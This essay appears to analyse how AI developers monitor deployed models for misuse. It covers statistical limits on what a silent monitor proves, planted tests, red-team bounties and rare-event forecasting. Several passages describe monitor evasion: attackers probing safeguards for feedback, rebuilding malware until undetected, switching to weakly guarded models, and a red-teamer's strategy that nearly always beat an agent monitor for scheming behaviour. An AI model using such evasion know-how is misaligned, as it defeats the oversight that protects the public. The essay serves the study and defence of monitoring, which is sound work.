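Some customers have legitimate reasons to do what the filters are meant to block. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and offers it only to vetted customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for advanced security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A classifier that blocked exploits would make the product useless, and flagging them for review instead would send nearly everything to reviewers.

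Vetted customers are less likely to intend harm, but their access lets a malicious one do more damage. Suppose one ordinary customer in 10,000 intends serious harm, compared with one vetted customer in 100,000. If a malicious vetted customer can do 100 times as much damage as a malicious ordinary one, the expected harm per vetted customer is still ten times higher. So vetted customers need closer monitoring in other ways, even though the developer blocks less of what they do.

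A monitor for these accounts could check for a login from a new place, work on systems that the customer has no permission to test, or an employee using the model at a rate that doesn't fit the job. Because there are only a small number of vetted organisations, the developer's staff can also telephone a customer to ask about the activity, which would be impossible with millions of users. These checks would not catch a dishonest employee whose targets look the same as everyone else's.

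### Where the monitor can't reach

The developer has promised some customers not to keep their data, so only the real-time classifiers can monitor their use. Even with a 30-day limit, a reviewer never sees more than half of a 60-day project at once. The developer could keep only the exchanges that a classifier flags, or keep weekly scores and delete the text. Scores would show that an account had come close to the threshold for eight weeks running, but reviewers would have no text to check whether the reason was innocent. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

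When a model runs on another company's cloud, the developer and the cloud company may each have only part of the knowledge needed to monitor it. The cloud company knows who the customer is and may hold the prompts, while the developer knows the failure scenarios and has trained the classifiers. The developer can supply the classifiers along with the model. It can also agree with the cloud company on who reviews an alarm and who can suspend the customer, because each might otherwise reasonably expect the other to act.

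Monitoring can also have gaps inside the developer's own operation. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on contractor platforms that handled about 133 million exchanges in eleven months. If one exchange in a million were harmful, as in the cascade example, about 133 harmful exchanges would have passed with no classifier to block them, however good the classifiers were elsewhere.

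A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose how closely to monitor its use, so it has to judge the consequences before release. Meta usually makes this assessment on the model before applying safety measures, and promises to update its published risk report if a model moves from closed to open release. Companies that host open models could monitor their own customers, but an attacker can avoid these companies by renting computers and running the model on them.

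### Reading private conversations

People tell AI models about their health, marriages and business plans. Many would object to a system that examines all of this to find ten harmful conversations, even if nobody misused it. People write differently when they know someone may be reading. Stored conversations can also leak, and a government that learns of a system for detecting conversations about weapons may demand that it look for dissidents too.

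The cascade answers part of this. In the example, employees would read about 100 harmless conversations instead of 10,000, and only software would process the rest. Matching depth to consequence also helps, because it gives a developer a reason to keep a biology conversation longer while deleting a conversation about a divorce. There is still a danger that the list of monitored subjects will grow. Publishing the list, with a reason and retention period for each subject, would at least make the growth visible.

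OpenAI limits human review of outside customers' conversations more strictly than review of its own staff's. When monitoring flags a customer's agent, the case doesn't routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers. Instead, the user reviews a paused conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

Warning the user works well when an agent does something the user never wanted, but badly when the user is the attacker, because the warning goes to the person it is about. How well an alert to a business customer works depends on the customer. The insurance company's security team would have good reason to act on an alert about the fraudster's use of the company's key, while a company run by criminals would only learn that it had been noticed.

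### When to tell the police

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered telling the Canadian police but decided the case didn't meet its test for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The company has since loosened its test and told the Canadian government that it would now report such an account.

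The monitor worked in this case, but the ban that followed could not have prevented the attack. A ban stops only someone who still needs the model, and a shooting doesn't require one, so the only useful response is to warn someone who can physically intervene. There were about eight months to do so. Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense when deciding whether to call emergency services immediately, but it rules out warnings when there is still plenty of time to act.

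This doesn't mean that OpenAI should report everyone who writes about violence. If its reviewers found 1,000 worrying accounts a year and one of the owners went on to attack somebody, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress. Some of those visits would go badly, and other people in distress would stop confiding in the model. No one can be sure, either, that a report in June 2025 would have changed what happened in February.

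The threshold for a referral should depend on severity as well as probability. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *B* the harm that a referral would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm of reporting an innocent person, then a referral is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *B* is nine times *C*, *p* must be above 10%. If *B* is 999 times *C*, *p* only needs to be above 0.1%. So a credible sign of work on a pandemic weapon could justify a referral at a far lower probability than a threat to break someone's windows would. *B* includes only the harm that a referral would prevent, so it is smaller if the police can do little with the report.

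Numerical estimates of *p*, *B* and *C* would be mostly guesswork, but a developer could still publish the factors it considers. In the introduction to its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". That wording leaves the decision to the company, and users can't tell from it what would lead to a report.

### When the tier is wrong

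Misjudging a scenario's severity does more harm when monitoring is tiered, because a scenario in a low tier gets little monitoring, which yields little evidence that it belongs in a higher one. A company can easily focus on the wrong place, as OpenAI's summer of 2026 shows. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, Astra's possible Critical rating and the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from models other than Astra, in a test without the usual monitors.

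When developers are unsure which tier a model belongs in, they increasingly assume the higher one. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical before it had finished testing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but it found this increasingly difficult to rule out, and the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

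Caution of this kind is sensible when a wrong guess can't be reversed, but tiers serve no purpose if a company puts everything in the top one. The alternative is a minimum level of monitoring that applies everywhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now monitors all internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. That rule would catch some failures in work that nobody had thought dangerous, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI could have learned the message boards were important from a higher rating alone.

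Users can also move to a model with weaker monitoring. Anthropic's September report gives some support to this worry. Only one of the misuse cases it describes involved the more capable Fable or Mythos-class models, and the rest involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Attackers may have avoided the more capable models because they were closely guarded. But those models were also available to fewer people and for less of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026, and they may have cost more to use. Their stronger safeguards may also have worked by refusing attackers early. Anthropic could also have missed more misuse of its best models.

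If attackers respond to close monitoring by switching to another model, the benefit of the monitoring depends on how much their chance of success falls. Suppose close monitoring drives 100 attackers away from a model that would have given each a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes falls from ten to two if the next model gives them a 2% chance, but only to nine if it gives them a 9% chance. A developer should therefore apply the same monitoring tier to every model with the relevant ability, including last year's cheaper ones, and reconsider the tier when a small new model matches an old large one. It can't do this for competitors' models or for weights that anyone can download. Once those reach the same ability, the developer's monitoring protects mainly against attackers who don't bother to switch.

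## What the absence of alarms proves

The monitors for the worst scenarios should be silent almost all the time, because the failures they look for are so rare. A developer could describe a silent month in four ways:

- **No alarm sounded.** This is a fact about the monitor, and the developer can confirm it from the monitor's records.
- **No failure was found.** Staff reviewed any alarms, perhaps searched the records as well, and confirmed nothing.
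- **No failure happened.** This is a fact about the world, and it would be false if there had been even one failure that nobody noticed.
- **Failures are rarer than a given rate**, such as one in a million conversations. This is also about the world, but it allows for some failures.

The absence of alarms does not prove that no failure occurred. In the Medicare breach, no alarm sounded, and OpenAI found the breach only in a later review. A monitor can also raise hundreds of alarms that all turn out to be false.

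Companies often say they found no evidence of a problem, and readers easily take this to mean that there was no problem. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group of outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview on its launch day in April 2026. Anthropic responded that it was investigating and had found no evidence of any impact on its core systems. There may have been no impact, but readers can't tell how likely that is without knowing where Anthropic looked and what traces an impact would have left.

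### Five premises

Suppose a developer wants to claim that nobody used a stolen key to write fraudulent payment demands in September. Its monitor, which looks for bursts of near-identical demands, raised no alarm. To get from this silence to the claim, the developer needs five premises, and each can fail:

1. *The failure leaves an indicator.* A fraudster who asks for one polite reminder and fills in the customers' names with a spreadsheet produces no burst. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain goods for government and defence customers through other countries. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each looked mundane.
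2. *The monitor sees the activity.* The stolen key may belong to a customer whose contract forbids monitoring. The group that got into Mythos Preview included a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and guessed where the model was located from leaked information about the company's past practices. A monitor attached only to the accounts of approved customers would have missed them.
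3. *The monitor detects the failure at a known rate.* The developer measured a recall of 70% on emails in English, but the fraudster writes in Polish, for which nobody has measured it.
4. *That rate holds against someone trying to avoid detection.* The fraudster opens a cheap account, learns which wordings get it suspended, and uses the others with the stolen key.
5. *The monitor was running.* A software update on 4 September cuts the monitor off from one data centre, and nobody notices until the 19th. The monitor's records for that data centre show two weeks without an alarm.

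If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. The fifth premise is the easiest to check, because the developer can count how many conversations the monitor processed each hour. The fourth is much harder to check, because it depends on what somebody else will think of.

### What a clean random sample can show

When the premises hold, the developer can calculate how common failures could still be. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are failures and *r* the monitor's recall. The chance that a randomly chosen conversation is a failure and the monitor flags it is *rp*, so the chance that *n* such conversations produce no detection is

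(1 − *rp*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rpn*)

The developer then looks for the highest failure rate at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *rpn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

*p* ≤ 3 / (*rn*)

With a million conversations and a recall of 50%, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 in a million. A service that handles a billion conversations could therefore have up to 6,000 failures.

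| Conversations sampled | Recall | Upper bound per million | Failures this allows in a billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 50% | 600 | 600,000 |
| 1 million | 50% | 6 | 6,000 |
| 1 million | 10% | 30 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 50% | 0.06 | 60 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The recall is an estimate, so a cautious developer would use the lowest plausible value.

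The bound covers only the activity from which the developer drew the sample.

The bound also counts conversations, which may be the wrong unit. Suppose one person working on a weapon has 60 conversations with the model, out of a billion in total. A random sample of a million has about a 6% chance of including any of the 60, and with 50% recall the chance of detecting one is about 3%. The developer would almost certainly miss the weapons project, even though the bound of 6 in a million would be correct.

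For this scenario it is better to sample whole accounts, because the number of accounts is closer to the number of people. If the developer reviews 10,000 of its 200,000 accounts, recognises a weapons project half the time and finds none, the upper bound is 6 accounts in 10,000. That still allows for up to 120 such accounts.

Examining every conversation instead of a sample helps a great deal. If the monitor reads all billion conversations and has a 50% chance of catching each failure, the chance that it misses all of them halves with every additional failure. It would miss all of five failures only 3% of the time, so if it raised no alarms, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that there were at most four. But this calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If the fraudster has found a wording that the monitor never flags and uses it 5,000 times, the monitor will miss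 all 5,000.

### Why random sampling fails against an adversary

Random selection has one advantage against an adversary, who can't know which conversations the developer will examine. But recall is an average over the examples used to measure it, and an adversary can choose an approach that is detected less often than that average.

One of the AI companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

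Suppose that 12 of 12,000 techniques got past a developer's safeguards. A developer that tested the safeguards on a random selection of these techniques would find them about 99.9% effective. An adversary then sends a million requests using only those 12, and nearly all of the requests get through. If the developer checks a random sample of those requests with the same safeguards, it will find almost nothing, however large the sample. Recall for these requests is close to zero, so 3/(*rn*) is very large, but a developer that still assumes 99.9% recall will calculate a very small bound.

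Attackers can automate this search. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until none did. The group therefore used versions that the products were known to miss. The same method would work against a developer's monitor whenever the attacker can tell that it has raised an alarm, for example because the model refuses or the account gets banned.

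Attackers can't practise against a monitor that gives users no visible response, so its measured recall is more likely to hold against them. This is a reason to check a sample of traffic with a stronger monitor of this kind. Its recall may still fall, because an input that evades one classifier often evades another.

A clean sample from September also covers only how people used the system in September. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak on 1 October, the failure rate can rise a hundredfold overnight without any change to the model or the monitor.

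### A single event

A rate isn't much use for weight theft, which either happened or didn't. Here the developer can use Bayes' rule. Let *π* be the probability of a theft before considering the monitor, and *d* the probability that a theft would have set off an alarm by now. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the probability of a theft given that no alarm sounded is

*π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)]

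If the prior probability of a theft is 1% and the monitor had a 90% chance of detecting it, the absence of an alarm reduces that probability to about 0.1%. If the monitor had only a 30% chance of detecting it, the probability falls only to about 0.7%.

The result depends just as much on the developer's initial estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks there was a 10% chance that a government stole the weights should still put it at about 1.1% if the better monitor raises no alarm, and 7.2% if the worse one raises none. Nobody has good data for choosing between 1% and 10% as the initial estimate, so two sensible people using the same monitor can disagree tenfold about the probability of theft after it raises no alarm.

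The words "by now" also matter, because a slow theft that began yesterday has had little chance to set off an alarm. *d* is therefore lower for a theft that began last week than for one that began last spring, and the developer can be more confident that no theft began in the spring.

Improving a monitor helps only up to a point. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of the five premises fails so badly that the monitor detects nothing. Even if it would otherwise catch every theft, *d* can't exceed 90%, and the absence of alarms can't lower the 1% prior below about 0.1%. Adding an equally reliable monitor that fails for unrelated reasons would lower it to about 0.01%. For weight theft, one monitor might check outgoing data and the other might check records of who opened the files.

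### A guarantee about the other kind of error

Some monitors have a mathematical guarantee, which can make an absence of alarms seem more meaningful than it is. The sequential test for weight theft limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but it missed some kinds of leak every time in tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues.

A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, but it also catches nothing. To limit false alarms, the developer needs to know how honest servers behave, which it can learn by watching them. It would have to know how every thief behaves to limit misses, including thieves who have studied the monitor.

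The guarantee makes an alarm more informative. Suppose the prior probability of theft is 1%, the monitor catches half of all thefts, and the chance of a false alarm is 1%. An alarm then raises the probability of theft to about 34%, while silence lowers it only to about 0.5%. If the thief's changes look exactly like honest noise, the thief has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, the same as an honest server. Silence then leaves the probability of theft at 1%, even though the guarantee still holds.

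### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Aircraft control engineers faced the problem of proving very low failure rates decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. By the rule above, a failure-free test would have to last three times as long to support that failure rate with 95% confidence.

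Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the common faults appear early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

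Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record is worth to someone with no other information. If the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. A 50% chance of another billion clean hours requires a billion already observed. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the clean record, such as a good understanding of the design.

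The developer's past successes don't add much evidence either. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the probability that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An AI company that has protected nine models from theft could claim only about a 91% chance of protecting the tenth, even if it would have noticed every theft. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 contains a similar warning that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

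At the 500 million answers a day estimated earlier, a leading AI developer can collect a billion trials in two days. This is a large advantage, and it means the number of trials isn't what limits the developer. But the developer may never learn that an answer helped someone build a weapon, whereas an airline knows when a plane has crashed. Butler and Finelli note that a tester also has to determine whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. This check, which is extra work when testing an aircraft, may be the whole difficulty for an AI service.

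### Being cautious about prior beliefs

A clean record proves little alone, so the conclusion depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to avoid claiming more than those beliefs justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then takes the most cautious result from all the prior distributions that fit them.

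For example, suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and has no opinion about the other 20%. The assessor wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the failure rate is either exactly one in 10,000 or just above one in 1,000. A clean record of *n* uses then supports the claim with a confidence of

0.8 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.8 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.2 × 0.999^*n*)

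which is 91% after 1,000 uses and 99.7% after 5,000. But if the assessor had started with 80% confidence in the one-in-1,000 claim itself, and nothing stronger, the worst case would put all the probability right beside that line. No number of clean uses would raise the confidence above 80%. That seems harsh, but it shows how much of an ordinary Bayesian answer can come from details of the prior that nobody had reason to believe.

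In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the corresponding worst case for the probability that software will run without failing in future. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. This matters for AI developers because users copy each other's jailbreaks, so failures tend to come in groups.

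A clean record also loses value when conditions change, as they do whenever a developer releases a new model. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example with autonomous vehicles. The assessor starts with 80% confidence, and 200 failure-free test scenarios from the new setting raise it to 84.4%. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise it to about 89.9%, where it levels off. This limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including how sure they are that the new setting is no worse than the old one, so more clean history from the old setting can't substitute for those beliefs.

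The most practical suggestion from this field is to make claims about only a short period of operation at a time. Flight tests before approval might amount to 1,000 flights, while a successful type of aircraft makes tens of millions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of flights, when few aircraft are in service. If those months are free of failures, they support a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since formalised this approach for the staged release of autonomous vehicles.

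An AI developer could release a model in stages, first to 1,000 customers, then to 10,000, then to everyone. This should work fairly well for accidents, such as an agent that deletes files. It works less well for misuse, because the first 1,000 customers may be the ones the developer trusts most, and an attacker who can't get access during the early stages leaves no evidence during those stages.

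### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer can also learn from how close a model came to failing. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This measures risk even for a query that has never produced a failure.

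They measure this probability for a few hundred queries, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries. They write the elicitation probability as 10^(−*x*) and assume that the *x* of the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million (*x* = 6) and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (*x* = 4). The factor is two thirds, so the worst in 10,000 should have *x* ≈ 2.7, or a probability of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, but the trend suggests failures after release.

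Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Their forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or copying itself elsewhere, but only in multiple-choice questions.

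The overall risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that behaviour too rare to observe during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses the model.

Several newer methods try to estimate very small probabilities without running the model billions of times:

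- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion could, for instance, become nine steps of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure. The paper is concerned with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.
- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model is 10 million times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as only one ten-millionth of a failure.
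- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. Partway through its answers, they shift effort to the ones that seem to be heading towards the failure, judging this from the model's internal activations.

These methods estimate how often a model would fail on a given kind of query, but they don't predict which queries people will send. Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, and that adversaries don't adapt. Their largest test extrapolated to about 1,000 times as many queries, so going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion in use would mean trusting the trend over another factor of 1,000. All the methods also need some way to recognise a failure in the output, and if it misses half the failures, the estimate will probably be too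 low.

Elicitation probabilities may be most useful in monitoring for distinguishing between two months without alarms. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use. If the most dangerous query in September had a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in October had a one-in-ten chance, the developer was safe in September but only lucky in October, even though the alarm records would be the same.

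### A statement by Anthropic

The introduction to Anthropic's September report says that only one of its misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. A reader might conclude that people rarely misuse the company's most capable models.

The sentence doesn't support that conclusion because it describes only the cases in the report. Anthropic chose those cases and says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. The total number of misuse cases is certainly much larger. Anthropic's study of attack techniques covered 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse alone, though over a partly different period.

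Suppose Anthropic had found 1,000 operations in the period the report covers, 40 of which used its most capable models to write ordinary spam. An editor choosing the 30 most novel operations would leave out all 40. The published sentence would still be true, but Anthropic would know of 40 counterexamples to what readers took it to mean. Readers also could not apply the 3/(*rn*) bound to the 30 published cases, because the bound requires a random sample of use and these cases would be selected from misuse Anthropic had already found.

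However, serious misuse of the most capable models would be notable almost by definition, so an editor looking for notable cases would want to include it. Its absence is some evidence that Anthropic hadn't found any, or at least none it was ready to publish, but it isn't evidence about misuse that Anthropic failed to find.

The section on cyber operations makes a stronger claim, that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos". If this refers to all activity on those models, it reports that no failure was found, and the result doesn't depend on which cases were selected. But it could refer only to the cases in that section, since the same sentence begins with them. The broad reading doesn't fit well with the report's account of Zhipu, apparently the one exception. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when the safeguards degraded its results, and switched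 to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic presumably counts this as distillation and not as a cyber operation.

The Zhipu case is better evidence for Fable's safeguards than the absence of other cases, because it shows an actual attempt and what stopped it. But it is only one attempt, and the company needed a large number of good answers, so someone who needed only a few might not have given up.

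The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview don't appear among the misuse cases either, although they gained access during the report's period. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that they had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Using a restricted model without permission breaks the terms of access, so it is misuse in the sense used here. Anthropic's sentence is still true because it covers only the cases in the report, and "malicious activity" may not include people who were only curious.

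To claim that a failure did not occur, Anthropic would have to name the failure and the period, and publish how many conversations with these models it examined and how it chose them. It would also need to give the share of real misuse its monitors catch, which is the hardest of these numbers to obtain.

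## Measuring how much a monitor misses

A monitor's recall, the share of failures it catches, is hard to measure because the failures it misses look like ordinary activity in the records. To estimate recall, the developer needs a set of failures it knows about independently of the monitor, so that it can check how many the monitor caught. It can stage these failures, pay people to produce them, or find them through a second monitor, a later search or reports from victims. The estimate will be too high if these failures are easier to detect than failures in general, and too low if they are harder.

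### Planted tests

For a planted test, staff write a realistic record of a failure, insert it into live activity, and see whether anyone raises the alarm. To test the monitor for payment fraud, they might send 50 staged bursts of payment demands through test accounts. If the monitor catches 40, its estimated recall is 80%, and the true figure is probably between 66% and 90%.

The test should continue until a person has made a decision. Later filters can discard a flagged attack before a human reviewer sees it, so GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a reviewer. GovAI also wants developers to publish how long detection takes and how many staged attacks reviewers escalate. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed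 training environments as false alarms.

In April 2026, Anthropic published one small test of the filters that screen what its first monitor flags, for the monitoring of AI agents that its own staff use. Anthropic inserted five staged transcripts into a day's traffic, and the filters forwarded four. With five tests, the true share of such transcripts that they forward could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The filters discard 95% of the flags they receive, and Anthropic regularly changes them without measuring recall again. They also discarded two real incidents that the first monitor had flagged, in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

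The next table shows how much the first monitor's recall depended on the test.

| What the monitor had to catch | Share flagged |
|---|---:|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Agents attempting a hidden side task | 97% |
| A deliberately hard set of cases | 87% |
| Real transcripts that showed recklessness or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
| The hard set, presented in the least favourable way | 32% |

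Anthropic considers the last row less representative of real use, because in practice the monitor examines each transcript many times. There are too few real transcripts to prove much, but the results on them fit the suspicion that artificial failures are easier to catch. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service for detecting harmful text, found recall of 93.6% on overt cases and 88.2% on subtle ones. People who write staged failures probably lean towards overt ones, because everyone has to agree that the case is a failure.

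*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses two counting rules that would improve most planted tests. It counts a miss when the monitor returns an error on a known failure, which is right because nobody would have received a warning. It also calculates uncertainty from families of related cases rather than single cases, since fifty versions of one email are closer to one test than to fifty.

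A planted test measures recall only in the part of the service where staff plant it. The blog rud.is (2026), discussing Anthropic's August risk report, points out that the cyber incidents behind a higher risk rating all occurred where the company sampled 0.2% of activity. A monitor that examines 0.2% of activity catches only about one failure in 550, even with 90% recall on the activity it examines.

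Developers can also use a planted test to check that the monitor is running. The Next Web reported that a setting intended for internal use switched off both the biological classifiers' blocking and the logging of what they flagged on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Sending each platform an obviously harmful test request every day could have exposed this within a day or two. Anthropic had said in May 2025 that it tested its safeguards for consistency across its products, but those tests evidently left out the contractor platforms or missed the problem for eleven months.

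Such a check needs a rule for how many misses should cause concern. If the monitor normally catches 90% of the test requests and staff send one every hour, a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. Three misses in a row would happen by chance only one time in 1,000, so the developer would know within about three hours that something had probably broken.

### Paying people to get past the safeguards

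In red-teaming, people try to defeat a safeguard with the developer's permission. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

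These numbers measure effort, not the classifiers' recall. All 339 people had defeated the classifiers at least once, but the count of people doesn't give the share of harmful requests that got through. Effort may be the more useful measure for a scenario in which a non-expert needs dozens of answers.

Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to defeat, because they were different and smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. It added that some questions are easier to get answered than others, and that attackers would adapt to this new kind of safeguard. The challenge also gave participants feedback that a real attacker wouldn't get, from an automatic grader that told them how good their answers were. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question.

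The 2026 results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are more relevant because they concern a system built for production use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. No participant got all eight answers at that level of detail.

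| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The production system has the best figure, but it rests on a single discovered vulnerability. If the system were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The production system is probably better, especially since three newer systems all outperformed the old one, but how much better is uncertain.

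The skill of the participants matters too. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer every question in close to full detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In a similar exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's offline monitor for internal agents. The current monitor withstood roughly three quarters of the employee's medium-effort strategies but caught almost none of the attempts that used the best one, a weakness that an average over strategies would hide. Anthropic says the exercise found nothing as severe as the weaknesses the company already knew about.

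A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, can also measure the offline monitor's recall. Participants must submit a working jailbreak to get paid, so the developer learns which accounts got past the real-time classifiers. The developer can then run the offline monitor on those accounts, without marking them as part of the bounty, and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 17 of 20 accounts, its estimated recall is 85%. Anthropic planned in 2025 to use its bounty accounts this way. These cases matter most for the offline monitor because the real-time classifiers have already failed on them.

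The estimated catch rate will probably be too high. Participants have permission to attack the model, so they don't hide, and they may send thousands of failed attempts before one works. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak might send only 30 requests. The developer can reduce this bias by showing the monitor only 30 requests sent after the jailbreak worked.

The bounty also misses jailbreaks that people would rather keep or sell. If the best ones go to criminals, the developer can measure recall only on the rest. Anthropic's rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and the top reward equals $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. The company said it would look for black-market sales of universal jailbreaks and consider paying more if they sold for higher prices.

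### Comparing two monitors

A developer can estimate the total number of real failures by using two monitors and a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose monitor A finds 40 confirmed cases of fraud in a month's traffic, monitor B finds 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40 cases, so its recall seems to be 30%. If B's 30 cases are 30% of the total, the total is

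40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the monitors found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different cases, so both missed an estimated 42. With only 12 shared cases, chance alone could move the estimated total of 100 by about 30 in either direction.

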